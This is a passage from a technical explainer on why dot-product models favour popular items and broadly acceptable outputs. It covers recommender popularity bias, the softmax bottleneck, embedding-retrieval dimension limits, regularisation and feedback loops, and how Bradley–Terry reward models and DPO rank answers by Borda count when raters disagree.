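where none of the λs is negative. Its score is the score of L plus a sum of terms that are all zero or more, so s scores at least as high as L. These songs fill a cone with its tip at L that opens towards the hits. It includes every song between L and a hit, and also those beyond the hit in the same direction.

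Suppose a listener likes the hits slightly more than her niche favourite but can't stand imitations of them. If the imitations lie inside the cone, the model can rank her favourite above them only by also ranking it above at least one hit. The cone grows as more hits or niche songs join the two groups, and Ohsaka and Togashi conclude that dot-product models may never avoid popularity bias completely. More dimensions should reduce the bias, because the chance that a randomly placed song falls inside a cone of fixed width shrinks exponentially with d. In their experiments, too, low-dimensional models recommended more popular items.

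### The same limit in language models

A language model has the same structure at its output. It summarises the text so far in a vector h, the hidden state, and scores each possible next word by the dot product of h with the word's embedding w. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word) = exp(h · w) / Σ exp(h · w′)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Texts take the place of people, and words the place of songs.

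Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, considered a table of the true log probabilities, with a row for every context and a column for every word. The table's rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. A model with d-dimensional vectors can only produce a table of scores with rank at most d. Adding a constant to every score in a row leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and doing this across the table can change its rank by at most one. So if d is less than the true table's rank minus one, the model gets the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however powerful the network that computes h.

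Language models in 2017 had a few hundred dimensions and vocabularies of up to about 100,000 words. Yang and colleagues hypothesised that the true table has a very high rank, but they could not prove it because nobody knows the true probabilities. To support this, they computed several softmaxes from different hidden states and averaged the probabilities. On a standard collection of news text, this lowered perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. Averaging the hidden states instead would not remove the limit, because their average is a single vector.

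Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, found a case where adding dimensions does not help. In their example, a jester debates whether to bow first to the woman or the king, and the model must predict whom he chooses. OpenAI's GPT-2 gives "king" a probability of 0.70, "queen" 0.15 and "woman" only 0.05.

The embeddings of the four words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" tend to form a parallelogram, because "queen" differs from "king" in much the same way as "woman" does from "man". If the parallelogram is exact, then for every hidden state

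h · king + h · woman = h · queen + h · man

If "king" and "woman" both outscored "queen" and "man", the left side would be larger than the right, so "king" and "woman" can't take the top two places. The words "queen" and "man" have the same midpoint as the two right answers and interfere with them, like the song at 5. Chang and McCallum prove that similar conflicts arise for any group of words whose embeddings are linearly dependent and lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin.

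Real embeddings form only approximate parallelograms. If the parallelogram were exact, the product of the probabilities of "king" and "woman" would equal the product for "queen" and "man". In the jester example the products are 0.035 and 0.003, so the geometry alone did not prevent GPT-2 from ranking the right words first. Chang and McCallum suggest that a model may fail to learn the hidden state that produces this ranking, or that this state would give other words the wrong probabilities.

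Using a single vector seems to make predictions only modestly worse on average. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) let GPT-2 use separate hidden states for words already in the text and for the most likely candidates, along with word embeddings that vary with the context. Perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 24.28 to 23.42 (3.5%) for the small GPT-2 and from 20.12 to 19.71 (2%) for the medium one. Few sentences are as ambiguous as the jester's, so an average over all text would hide a large effect on those few. Chang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5, a far larger model, had not completely solved the problem, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still lists the bottleneck as a partial limit on what models can express in practice.

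### A search test built from likes

Embedding-based search engines score documents by the dot product of a query vector and a document vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions such an engine needs if every set of k documents out of n is the right answer to some query. They scale all vectors to length 1 and require a margin, a gap in score that separates relevant items from irrelevant ones. With margin γ, every relevant document scores at least 2γ above every irrelevant one. The number of dimensions must then satisfy

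d ≥ ln(number of possible sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

The proof is a packing argument. If two queries have different answers, they must rank some pair of documents in opposite orders, with a wide enough gap that the query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore cannot overlap, and a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 + γ can hold at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them. For a million documents and γ = 0.1, an engine needs at least 12 dimensions when k = 2 and 52 when k = 10.

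Training needed far more dimensions. Weller and colleagues let gradient descent adjust every query and document vector directly, with no text involved, and added documents until training could no longer find vectors that retrieved every pair correctly. The limit was 36 documents in 10 dimensions, 120 in 20 and 626 in 45. A cubic curve fitted to these results gives a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions, although that extrapolates far beyond 45.

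The LIMIT dataset was built to test real search models. Each document lists what one invented person likes, and each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Exactly two people match each query, and they always come from the same group of 46. That group has 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. The full version adds 49,954 people who match no query. Recall at 100 is the share of right answers that a model places in its first 100 results.

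| Method | Full version, recall at 100 | 46 people, recall at 2 | 46 people, recall at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.2% | 4% | 43% |
| Qwen3 Embedding, 4,096 dimensions | 4.8% | 19.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini Embedding, 3,072 dimensions | 10.0% | 33.7% | 87.9% |
| Promptriever, 4,096 dimensions | 18.9% | 54.3% | 97.7% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, several vectors per document | 54.8% | 83.5% | 99.1% |
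| BM25, word matching | 93.6% | 97.8% | 100% |

The task is easy for a system that processes the query and the documents together. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it received the 46 documents in one prompt. BM25, a word-matching method, does well because the queries repeat words from the documents. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked things with synonyms, BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89%, to below the scores of most of the embedding models.

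Scores rose with the number of dimensions. Weller and colleagues take this as evidence of a fundamental limit, but their other results suggest that a shortage of dimensions was not the main obstacle on this dataset. Free vectors could represent all the pairs of 46 documents in 12 dimensions. When they trained a model on the test queries themselves, a version with only 32 dimensions placed 98.4% of the right answers in its first ten results. When they trained it on similar queries about other things, even the version with 1,024 dimensions placed only 2.8% there. Suitable vectors therefore exist in few dimensions, but the model did not learn to compute them for likes it had not trained on.

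### How many dimensions are enough

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, reached a much more optimistic answer to the same problem. They begin with a weaker requirement, that each person's liked items score above zero and all others below it, by any amount. The sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions that allows this. Earlier work had shown that if nobody likes more than k items, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough, however many items there are. Fewer are not enough if there are at least 3k + 1 items and every set of k items is some person's complete list of liked items.

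The construction adds a constant term to the polynomial embedding from the running example, giving (1, x, x², …, x²ᵏ). A score that is positive at k chosen songs and negative at all others needs at most 2k sign changes, one on each side of each chosen song, and a polynomial of degree 2k can provide them. So 41 dimensions are enough for k = 20, however many songs there are.

But the margin can be tiny. Suppose there are 11 songs, at the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the listener likes only those at 2 and 8. If we rescale the positions to run from −1 to 1, scale all vectors to length 1 and put the sign changes halfway between neighbouring songs, the margin is about 0.009. With 101 songs on the same line, and still only two that she likes, it drops to about 0.00009. For k = 20 and a million songs, Bangachev and colleagues' general guarantee is a margin of about 4 × 10⁻²⁵³. With margins this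 small, even a tiny rounding error in the stored vectors could change which songs the model recommends.

With unlimited dimensions, it is easy to get close to the largest possible margin. If every song has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and a listener's vector is built from equal parts of their k favourites, each favourite scores 1/√k and every other song scores zero. A threshold halfway between these scores gives a margin of 1/(2√k), which Bangachev and colleagues prove is essentially the best possible when k is a small share of the catalogue. This margin is 0.11 for k = 20 and 0.05 for k = 100. Weller and colleagues calculate that 100 relevant documents out of a million need at least 425 dimensions for a margin of 0.1, but under this limit no number of dimensions can provide that margin.

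One dimension per song is impractical, and the main result of Bangachev and colleagues is that nearly the same margin is possible with far fewer. The number needed is of the order of

k × ln(n/k)

For k = 20 and n = one million, this is about 216 before an unknown constant factor. For a billion songs it is about 355. They also prove that a margin of order 1/√k cannot be had in a lower order of dimensions if every set of k items is someone's list. The requirements for 20 favourites among a million songs are then:

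| Requirement | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Favourites above all other songs, by any margin | 41 |
| Margin of 0.10 | at least 98 |
| Close to the best margin, 0.11 | a constant times 216 |
| A separate direction for every song | about a million |

The 98 comes from Weller and colleagues' formula, so the two papers' theorems are consistent. One paper gives a minimum, and the other gives a minimum of higher order and proves that this order is achievable.

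The proof starts with item vectors that have the best margin in a large space and projects them at random into a smaller one. To avoid tracking the listener vectors, Bangachev and colleagues reverse the vector of every item a listener doesn't like and leave the others unchanged. A vector for that listener with margin m exists exactly when no weighted average of these item vectors is shorter than m. The projection therefore has to preserve only the lengths of such averages. This takes fewer dimensions than an older argument, which preserved every listener's score for every item and needed on the order of k² ln n dimensions.

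The figure of 216 shows how the requirement grows and is not a recommended size. With the constants in the proof, keeping even half of the best margin for a million songs would take about 100 million dimensions, far more than the million needed to give every song its own. The true constant is probably far smaller. Real listeners should also need fewer dimensions than the theorem requires, because it covers every possible set of 20 favorite songs and real listeners' favorites make up only some of those sets.

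### What training finds

Training may fail to find good vectors even when they exist. When Weller and colleagues trained their free vectors with a loss called InfoNCE, they needed about 29 dimensions for 240 documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with both InfoNCE and a sigmoid loss. For k = 2 and up to 240 items, the sigmoid loss succeeded in close to five dimensions, the theoretical minimum, almost regardless of the number of items. It also consistently produced larger margins than InfoNCE.

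The sigmoid loss treats each pair of a person and an item as a separate yes-or-no question. For an item the person likes, the loss is

ln(1 + exp(−(t × u · v − b)))

where t and b set the scale and the threshold, and for other items the sign inside the exponential is reversed. The total can approach zero only if every item is on the correct side of the threshold. InfoNCE, in the form that Bangachev and colleagues analyse, instead applies a softmax across all items and penalises each liked item for having a share below one. If the listener likes two songs, they compete for the same probability. The best possible result is half each, which leaves a loss of 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39. The loss also grows if the two scores differ, even when both songs are far above everything else. Training therefore puts effort into making her favourites equal that it could have spent on separating them from other songs.

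The formula that Weller and colleagues give for their own experiments adds the shares of the relevant documents together, so those documents no longer compete with each other. But the loss becomes small as soon as one relevant document outscores the irrelevant ones, so training does little to raise the score of a second. For a listener with two peaks, a model could reach a low loss by finding only one of them.

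Changing the loss may not be enough in practice. Bangachev and colleagues tested only free vectors, with two or three relevant items per query. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that sigmoid losses can solve the free-vector problem in fewer dimensions, but write that text-search researchers almost never use them because they perform worse. A loss can fit known pairs very well and still predict new ones less well.

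A model can fit a song's vector freely to listeners' choices only if the song already has listeners. For a new song, it must compute the vector from the sound, the lyrics or a description, so the smoothness assumption applies again. If the network that computes the vectors has a Lipschitz constant L, two songs at distance D in content get vectors at most L × D apart, and their scores from a listener vector of length 1 also differ by at most L × D. For the model to score one song at least m above the threshold and the other at least m below it, the songs must therefore be at least 2m/L apart in content. If a listener loves one of two closer songs and dislikes the other, the model can't separate them by that margin, however many dimensions the vectors have.

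Training can avoid this limit by moving the songs, but one person has little influence on where a song with many listeners goes. If many people love the genres at 2 and 8 and dislike what lies between, training tends to move the songs at 5 out of the way. If almost no one else shares the listener's combination of tastes, the model has to fit her vector to song positions set mostly by other people's tastes.

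## Why does training pull people with rare tastes towards popular items?

Even when a dot-product model can represent a listener's tastes well, it has to estimate her vector from her ratings. Most systems regularise this estimate by penalising long vectors. The penalty is equally strong in all directions, but most people rate mainly popular items, so it most weakens the tastes with the fewest ratings.

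### How a penalty shrinks a niche taste

Suppose that the song embeddings v are already known and that a listener's rating of each song is u · v plus a random error. Ridge regularisation chooses the u that minimises

Σ (rating − u · v)² + λ‖u‖²

where ‖u‖ is the length of u and λ is the strength of the penalty. Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, illustrate its effect with nine mainstream items, which all have the vector (1, 0), and one niche item with the vector (0, 1). A listener's own vector then holds her liking for each kind. On average, the method estimates each liking at a share

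e / (e + λ)

of its true size. Here e measures how much data lies along a direction, and is the sum of the squared components of the rated items in that direction. It is 9 for the mainstream direction and 1 for the niche one, so with λ = 1 the method keeps 90% of the mainstream liking and 50% of the niche liking. Weight decay in neural networks follows the same formula, with an eigenvalue in place of e.

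A listener whose true vector is (0.6, 0.8) prefers the niche song, but with λ = 1 the model's average estimate of her vector is (0.54, 0.40), so it usually ranks the mainstream songs first. The average estimate favors the mainstream songs at any λ above about 0.39. If her ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the model gets her main preference wrong 17% of the time with no penalty and 89% of the time with λ = 1. For a listener with the opposite taste, (0.8, 0.6), the same penalty cuts the error rate from 17% to almost zero.

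If nine in ten listeners have the mainstream taste and one in ten has the niche taste, setting λ = 1 lowers the overall error rate from 17% to 9% but gets nearly all the niche listeners wrong. A developer who compares overall error rates would choose this setting unless the test gives niche listeners extra weight. More data would also help. With 90 mainstream songs and ten niche ones, the same penalty gives an average estimate of (0.59, 0.73), which puts her tastes in the right order.

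### When creators follow the estimate

Wang and colleagues ask how much regularisation produces the recommendations that users truly like most. In their simple example with a fixed catalogue, the outcome depends only on whether the model ranks the right kind of item first. The best regularisation penalty is therefore strong for mainstream users and weak for niche users.

When creators adapt their work to win recommendations, too strong a penalty harms mainstream users as well as those with rare tastes. The platform cannot see a user's true taste, so it rewards creators for matching its estimate. Wang and colleagues prove that in equilibrium, where no creator can gain by being the only one to change, enough creators match the estimate exactly to fill every recommendation slot. Any bias in the estimate then carries over into the content. With many items, the best λ for mainstream users is lower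 than it would be with a fixed catalogue.

Their simulations mostly agree:

| Users | Best λ, fixed catalogue | Best λ, competing creators |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, mainstream tastes | 10 or more | 0 to 1 |
| Simulated, niche tastes | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| MovieLens-100k, film ratings | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Amazon Instant Video ratings | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

The real datasets supplied only the starting vectors, and a simple rule simulated the creators' behaviour. The welfare measure is also a dot product, which gives blends high scores. If creators respond to the estimate (0.54, 0.40) with a song that points in the same direction, the niche listener's calculated liking for it is 0.96, compared with 0.80 for the original niche song. Someone who loves two genres but dislikes mixtures of them would not benefit from that song.

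### Why popular items line up

So far the song vectors were fixed, but most recommenders learn them from the same listeners. Many use a pairwise ranking loss called BPR, short for Bayesian personalised ranking. For a listener u, a song i that she has played and a song j that she hasn't, the loss is

−ln σ(u · i − u · j)

where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the played song as the winner.

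Each training step moves i's vector a little towards u. Early in training, the total pull on a song is therefore roughly proportional to

(number of fans) × (average vector of those fans)

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* that training lines up the vectors of popular items along one direction. A hit has so many different fans that their average taste is close to that of all listeners. Training therefore pulls every hit in nearly the same direction, and pulls the biggest hits hardest. A niche song has a few similar fans, so training pulls it less strongly and in a different direction.

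Liu and colleagues find this "popularity direction" by subtracting the average vector of the least popular items from that of the most popular ones. In a model trained on MovieLens-1M, an item's position along this direction correlated with its popularity at 0.99. The definition guarantees some correlation, but not such a close fit for the items in between. The argument is weaker for some hits, for example one whose fans are nearly all teenagers, because the average of its fans may be far from the average of all listeners.

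An item with a long vector can score highly even when it points in a different direction from a person's main taste. If a hit has the vector (3, 0), a niche song has (0, 1) and a listener has (0.3, 0.8), the hit scores 0.9 and the niche song 0.8. Training could lower the hit's score by moving the listener's vector away from the popularity direction, here the first coordinate, but training on each hit in her history moves it back.

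Weight decay also makes popular items' vectors longer than rare items' vectors. *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering* (Loveland, Ju and colleagues, 2025) showed this for losses that depend only on the angle between vectors. A step under such a loss moves a vector at right angles to itself, which lengthens it slightly, while weight decay shortens every vector at every step. But each step uses only a small batch of the data. If a batch holds 0.1% of all plays, a song with 1,000 plays appears in about 63% of batches and a song with ten plays in about 1%. The popular song gets far more lengthening steps, so its vector ends up longer.

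Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, used singular value decomposition to split the table of predicted scores for every person and item into simple patterns, ordered by strength. In all the models and datasets they compared, the strongest pattern across items matched popularity with a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. A close match is unsurprising when most scores are positive, but gradient descent also learned this pattern first, and many weaker ones were still growing when training ended, much as networks fit slow waves before fast ones. On data from Douban, a Chinese review site, the most popular 20% of items had 86.3% of the interactions but filled 99.7% of the recommendation slots.

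### Correcting the popularity direction

Liu and colleagues' correction adjusts each person's vector after ordinary training and leaves the item vectors unchanged. It learns two numbers per person. The first sets how far the vector moves along the popularity direction, usually away from popular items. The second sets how far it moves towards the average of the person's apparent favourites (the 30% of items in their history that the model scores highest). While learning these numbers, the method applies the popularity adjustment only to items the person has not chosen and the preference adjustment only to items they have chosen.

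They tested the correction on five models with data from Amazon, Yelp and the Chinese shopping site Tmall. Their main measure, mean reciprocal rank, gives a list 1 point if its first relevant item is at the top, half a point if it is second, and so on. The correction raised this score by 6% to 29%. On Tmall, the average popularity of the recommended items also fell by 21% to 47%, so these models had been recommending popular items more than was needed for accuracy.

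Most of the improvement came from moving people towards their own favourites. For the simplest model on Tmall, the full correction raised the score from 0.0599 to 0.0677. The score was still 0.0672 when the popularity adjustment was left out of the final vector, but only 0.0591, below the original, when the preference adjustment was left out. The popularity direction was more useful while the method was learning the adjustments, since using the preference direction for both kinds of item gave only 0.0645. For a listener with two peaks, though, the average of her favourites again points between her genres.

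### What small models recommend

Reducing the number of dimensions has a similar effect to a strong penalty, because a small model must drop the weaker patterns completely. Ohsaka and Togashi measured this with a widely used form of matrix factorisation, a dot-product model that learns a separate vector for each person and item:

| Dataset | Items | Dimensions tested |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 20M | 20,108 films | 64 to 4,096 |
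| Million Song Dataset | 41,140 songs | 64 to 4,096 |
| Epinions | 3,423 reviewed products | 8 to 512 |

On all three datasets, the smallest models recommended much more popular items than the larger ones, especially at the top of the list. Adding dimensions did not always make the recommendations less popular. On MovieLens, the recommended films were least popular with 512 dimensions, while accuracy levelled off at about 1,024. On the Million Song Dataset, the most accurate model also recommended the least popular songs.

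Ohsaka and Togashi found that larger models also had better catalogue coverage, the share of items that appear in at least one person's recommendations. On MovieLens and Epinions, some pairs of models had almost the same accuracy but very different coverage. A developer who compared only accuracy might choose the smaller model to save memory, without noticing that it never recommends a large part of the catalogue. These experiments do not show how much of the difference comes from the limit on the rankings a model can represent and how much from training that favours popular patterns.

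### Training on the model's own recommendations

A service's recommendations affect the data it collects next. Suppose it estimates the niche listener's tastes at (0.54, 0.40) and plays her ten more mainstream songs. On average, the estimate becomes (0.57, 0.40), which is more accurate for mainstream songs but still half the true value for niche songs. Ten niche songs would have raised the niche estimate to 0.73 and corrected the ranking.

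Ohsaka and Togashi simulated such a loop on MovieLens and the Million Song Dataset. They gave the model half of each person's history, had it recommend 50 new items to each person, and revealed which of those the person had chosen. They then added these choices to the data, retrained the model, and repeated the process several times.

On MovieLens, models with 128 and 256 dimensions did worse than a 64-dimensional model in the first round but better in later ones. On both datasets, the larger models' advantage grew over the next few rounds. In the Million Song Dataset, the 64-dimensional model found a reasonable share of people's songs, but the songs it found came from a small part of the catalogue. A standard test covers only the first round, so it can underestimate the disadvantage of a small model. The simulation uses only choices people had already made, so it cannot show whether recommendations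 change their tastes.

Feedback loops can increase the variety in each person's choices while reducing variety overall. Suppose ten listeners each play a different niche song, and a service then gets them all to play the same two hits as well. Each listener now plays three songs instead of one, but the two hits account for two-thirds of all plays. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon data to simulate shoppers and regularly retrained the recommender. Individual diversity rose, while collective diversity fell and demand concentrated on a few products. With some recommenders, the shoppers' purchases also became more alike. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes similar research in which location recommendations concentrated people's visits in fewer places.

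### Do the estimates of different users grow alike?

Popularity bias could move everyone's vector towards the hits without making people harder to tell apart. If two listeners at (0, 1) and (0, 3) both move five units in the same direction, they are still two units apart. *Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback* (Medepalli, 2026) therefore subtracts the average user from every vector and studies the covariance C of the resulting vectors, which measures how much users differ.

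In his model, each BPR training step changes a user's vector to

(1 − ηγ)u + ηδ(i − j)

where i and j are the vectors of a chosen and an unchosen item, η is the step size and γ the strength of regularisation. The factor δ is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly and close to 0 when it confidently ranks it correctly. Medepalli treats δ as a constant, keeps the item vectors fixed and assumes that all the users draw their chosen items from the same popularity-weighted distribution. The average push is then the same for everyone and disappears when he subtracts the average user. The covariance changes, on average, to

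(1 − ηγ)² C + η²δ²Q

where Q is the covariance caused by the random choice of items during training. Regularisation shrinks the existing differences at every step, and random sampling creates new ones. When the step size is small, the two balance at

C = (ηδ² / 2γ) Q

The users' original differences have then vanished, and any differences between them now are due to chance. Much of this follows from assuming that everyone chooses from the same distribution, which rules out lasting differences in taste.

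The theorem also gives a phase boundary, a formula for whether the spread will shrink or grow. It shrinks if

ln det Q < ln det C₀ + d × ln(2γ / (δ²η))

where C₀ is the current covariance, d is the number of dimensions and det is the determinant, a measure of volume. For a 64-dimensional model of MovieLens-25M, the left side is −406. The right side is −31 with γ = 0.1, which predicts shrinking, and −473 with γ = 0.0001, which predicts growth. Both predictions had the right direction when Medepalli trained the user vectors with fixed item vectors. The typical variance per dimension fell by about 78% in the first case and rose about ninefold in the second.

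Regularisation as strong as 0.1 makes the recommender much less accurate, so a service would not use it. The realistic setting in these experiments is 0.0001. The formula gives a boundary of about 0.0003, which is fairly close to that setting, but the predicted shrinkage just beyond the boundary is slight.

Medepalli then ran the full feedback loop at the realistic setting. Over 50 rounds, a logarithmic measure of the vectors' spread fell by 1.75%, while with random recommendations it rose by 4.5%. The recommendations had therefore made the vectors somewhat more alike, but no measure of the recommendations showed a matching change. Users' lists instead became less alike, with their similarity falling from about 0.108 to between 0.07 and 0.08. An attempt to restore the lost spread slightly reduced accuracy, from 0.056 to 0.050 on a standard ranking measure.

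These results provide little evidence about whether niche listeners are harmed. The theorem covers only users whose choices resemble the popular distribution, and 58% of a random sample of MovieLens users did not meet that condition. Recommendations of unpopular items had also dropped to zero by the third round, before the spread began to shrink, so the experiment could not detect a further loss. In simulated data that met the other assumptions, the formula correctly predicted shrinkage under strong regularisation but wrongly predicted growth under weak regularisation, because δ did not stay constant.

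### When the popular guess is more accurate

Shrinkage can still be the best policy when a listener has rated only a few songs. Suppose that people's liking for a genre follows a bell curve with an average of 3.5 stars and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a single rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If a new listener gives one song in the genre five stars, the model can predict her liking in three ways:

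| Method | Prediction | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Trust her rating | 5.0 stars | 1.00 |
| Use everyone's average | 3.5 stars | 0.25 |
| Shrink her rating towards the average | 3.8 stars | 0.20 |

The errors are averaged over all listeners. The best λ is the variance of the rating errors divided by the variance of tastes, here 1/0.25 = 4, so a single rating gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Without shrinkage, a listener's own average is more accurate than everyone's average only after more than four ratings.

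In this example, shrinkage gives a lower expected squared error than using the single rating alone for about 99% of listeners. It gives a higher error for listeners whose liking for the genre is more than about 1.2 stars from the average. For someone who likes the genre 1.5 stars more than average, the expected squared error is 1.48 with shrinkage and 1.00 without it.

Kluver's *Evaluating Recommender Behavior For New Users* found that a baseline using simple averages also outperformed three common recommendation algorithms for a new user's first few ratings. After that, a form of matrix factorisation did best overall. For some users, the researchers gave the algorithms only a few past MovieLens ratings and tested them on the rest, as GroupLens' *Recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult* explains.

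*Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a much larger gap. Ranking films by popularity had a top-ten hit rate of 26.8%, compared with 0.8% for the paper's own method. But that method searched only a biased subset of the films, so having little data about each user does not fully explain the gap.

Tests on past choices can also exaggerate the value of popularity, since people are more likely to choose what a service has already shown them. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by using two small datasets in which people rated randomly selected items. Penalizing the popularity pattern improved ranking accuracy by about 2% on one and 6% on the other, so the original model had relied too heavily on popularity. But in their other tests, accuracy fell when the penalty was too strong, because popularity also partly reflects an item's quality or appeal.

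Loveland and colleagues likewise found that angle-based losses performed much worse without weight decay, which had been giving popular items longer vectors. They could get the same benefit by setting each vector's initial length according to the item's popularity, and could then adjust how strongly popularity counted. For one such loss, the best settings raised accuracy on unpopular items relative to popular ones by 76% on average, and overall accuracy by 1.7%.

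Popular recommendations also have advantages for a new listener. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that she probably knows the items well enough to rate them, and that familiar suggestions may help her trust the service. But most people like popular items, so her ratings of them reveal little about her taste. A service that starts with hits may please her sooner but take longer to discover the niche genre she loves.

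## What does a single reward model learn from people who disagree?

Suppose that a company asks 100 people how many sentences a chatbot's answers should have, and 60 say 2 while 40 say 10. The single number with the smallest average squared error is the mean:

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2

Suppose a company asks 100 people how long an answer should be, and 60 want two sentences while 40 want ten. A model trained with squared loss would predict the mean, 5.2, although nobody wants an answer of about five sentences. The average squared error is 15.4 there, compared with 25.6 at 2 and 38.4 at 10. Asking more people would not change the prediction if the split stayed the same. A model that minimised the average absolute error would predict the median, 2, which suits the majority but not the other 40.

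The company could avoid a middle length by scoring every length instead of predicting one. If each person gives 1 to their favourite length and 0 to all others, the average scores are 0.6 for two sentences, 0.4 for ten and 0 for five, so the averaged curve still has both peaks. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that squared loss on such scores recovers each option's average utility, where utility measures how much a person values an option. Reward models also score each answer, but they usually learn from comparisons, which do not in general recover average utility.

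### From comparisons to scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these chances. Training looks for the scores that make this product largest, which is the same as minimising its negative logarithm:

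loss = −Σ ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

This is the BPR loss from recommender systems, except that BPR's scores depend on a vector for the listener, while a standard reward model has no input for the person who made the choice.

If a share p of all raters choose A over B, the average loss on that pair is −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)), where d is the gap r_A − r_B. Its slope is σ(d) − p, so the best gap is

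d = ln( p / (1 − p) )

When 75% of the choices go to A, the reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. The gap is the same whether every rater picks A three times out of four or three-quarters of the raters always pick A and the rest never do.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer A to B by 0.5 and 20% prefer B to A by 4, and that each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. Members of the majority pick A 62% of the time and members of the minority 1.8% of the time. The pooled chance of choosing A is

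0.8 × 0.622 + 0.2 × 0.018 ≈ 0.502

so the reward model ranks A first, by a gap of 0.006. The average utility points the other way:

0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.4

The model and average utility differ because the logistic curve flattens out. Someone who prefers B by 4 already picks it 98% of the time, so a stronger preference can add only two percentage points. If the minority preferred B by 40, average utility would favour B by 7.6, but the model would favour it by only 0.008.

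Inconsistent choices help the minority here. The majority only slightly prefers A, so its members often pick B. If everyone always picked the answer they preferred, 80% of the choices would go to A and the gap would be 1.39 in A's favour.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example. A company trains a chatbot to help with college applications, using feedback from students who mostly come from richer families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the richer students, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

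### Borda count

When there are more than two answers, the reward model's ranking follows a voting rule from the 18th century. The Borda count of an answer is the average chance that it beats another answer:

BC(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda counts whenever something that affects people's choices, such as who the rater is, is not an input to the model. They call this missing information hidden context. The proof starts from the fact that the slope of the loss is zero at its minimum. Without regularisation, this means that for every answer a

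Σ σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

where both sums run over the other answers b. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts if a meets each other answer once, and the right side is the true expected number. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so it must have more actual wins too. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a model that can give any answer any score.

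*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for groups of raters who each follow the Bradley–Terry model, as in the 80–20 case. The proof is for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same logistic formula to train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without training a separate reward model.

If people choose without error, an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile across their individual rankings. Percentiles don't record the height of a peak. For the listener with two peaks, and songs evenly spaced from 0 to 10, the song at 2, which she likes at 1.00, is at her 100th percentile, and the song at 2.5, which she likes at 0.61, is at her 80th. The song at 3.5, which she likes at only 0.01, is at her 40th, and the song at 5, which she likes at 0.00, is at the bottom. A rise in her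 liking from 0.00 to 0.01 therefore adds twice as much to her contribution to the Borda count as a rise from 0.61 to 1.00. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the general effect as a preference for "breadth of acceptability rather than depth of support".

An answer that nobody loves can therefore win. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups judge summaries of different lengths:

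| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.498 | 0.503 | 0.498 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. Its lead in Borda count is tiny when choices are noisy, but would be 0.67 to 0.42 if everyone chose without error. It leads only because the third group mildly prefers it, and would come last without that group.

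Shirali and colleagues also simulated three groups of users whose favourite answers lay at −10, 0 and 10 on a circle of 40 positions. Average utility was highest around −10 and 10, yet DPO favoured answers near 0.

The Borda count also depends on how often raters see each alternative. Suppose two equally large groups judge three answers. The first group's utilities are 6, 1 and 4, and the second's are 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average utility. If the third answer makes up 2% of the alternatives, the pooled ranking puts the second answer above the first. At 4%, it puts the first above the second, although nobody's opinion of either has changed. This reversal occurs even with unlimited data.

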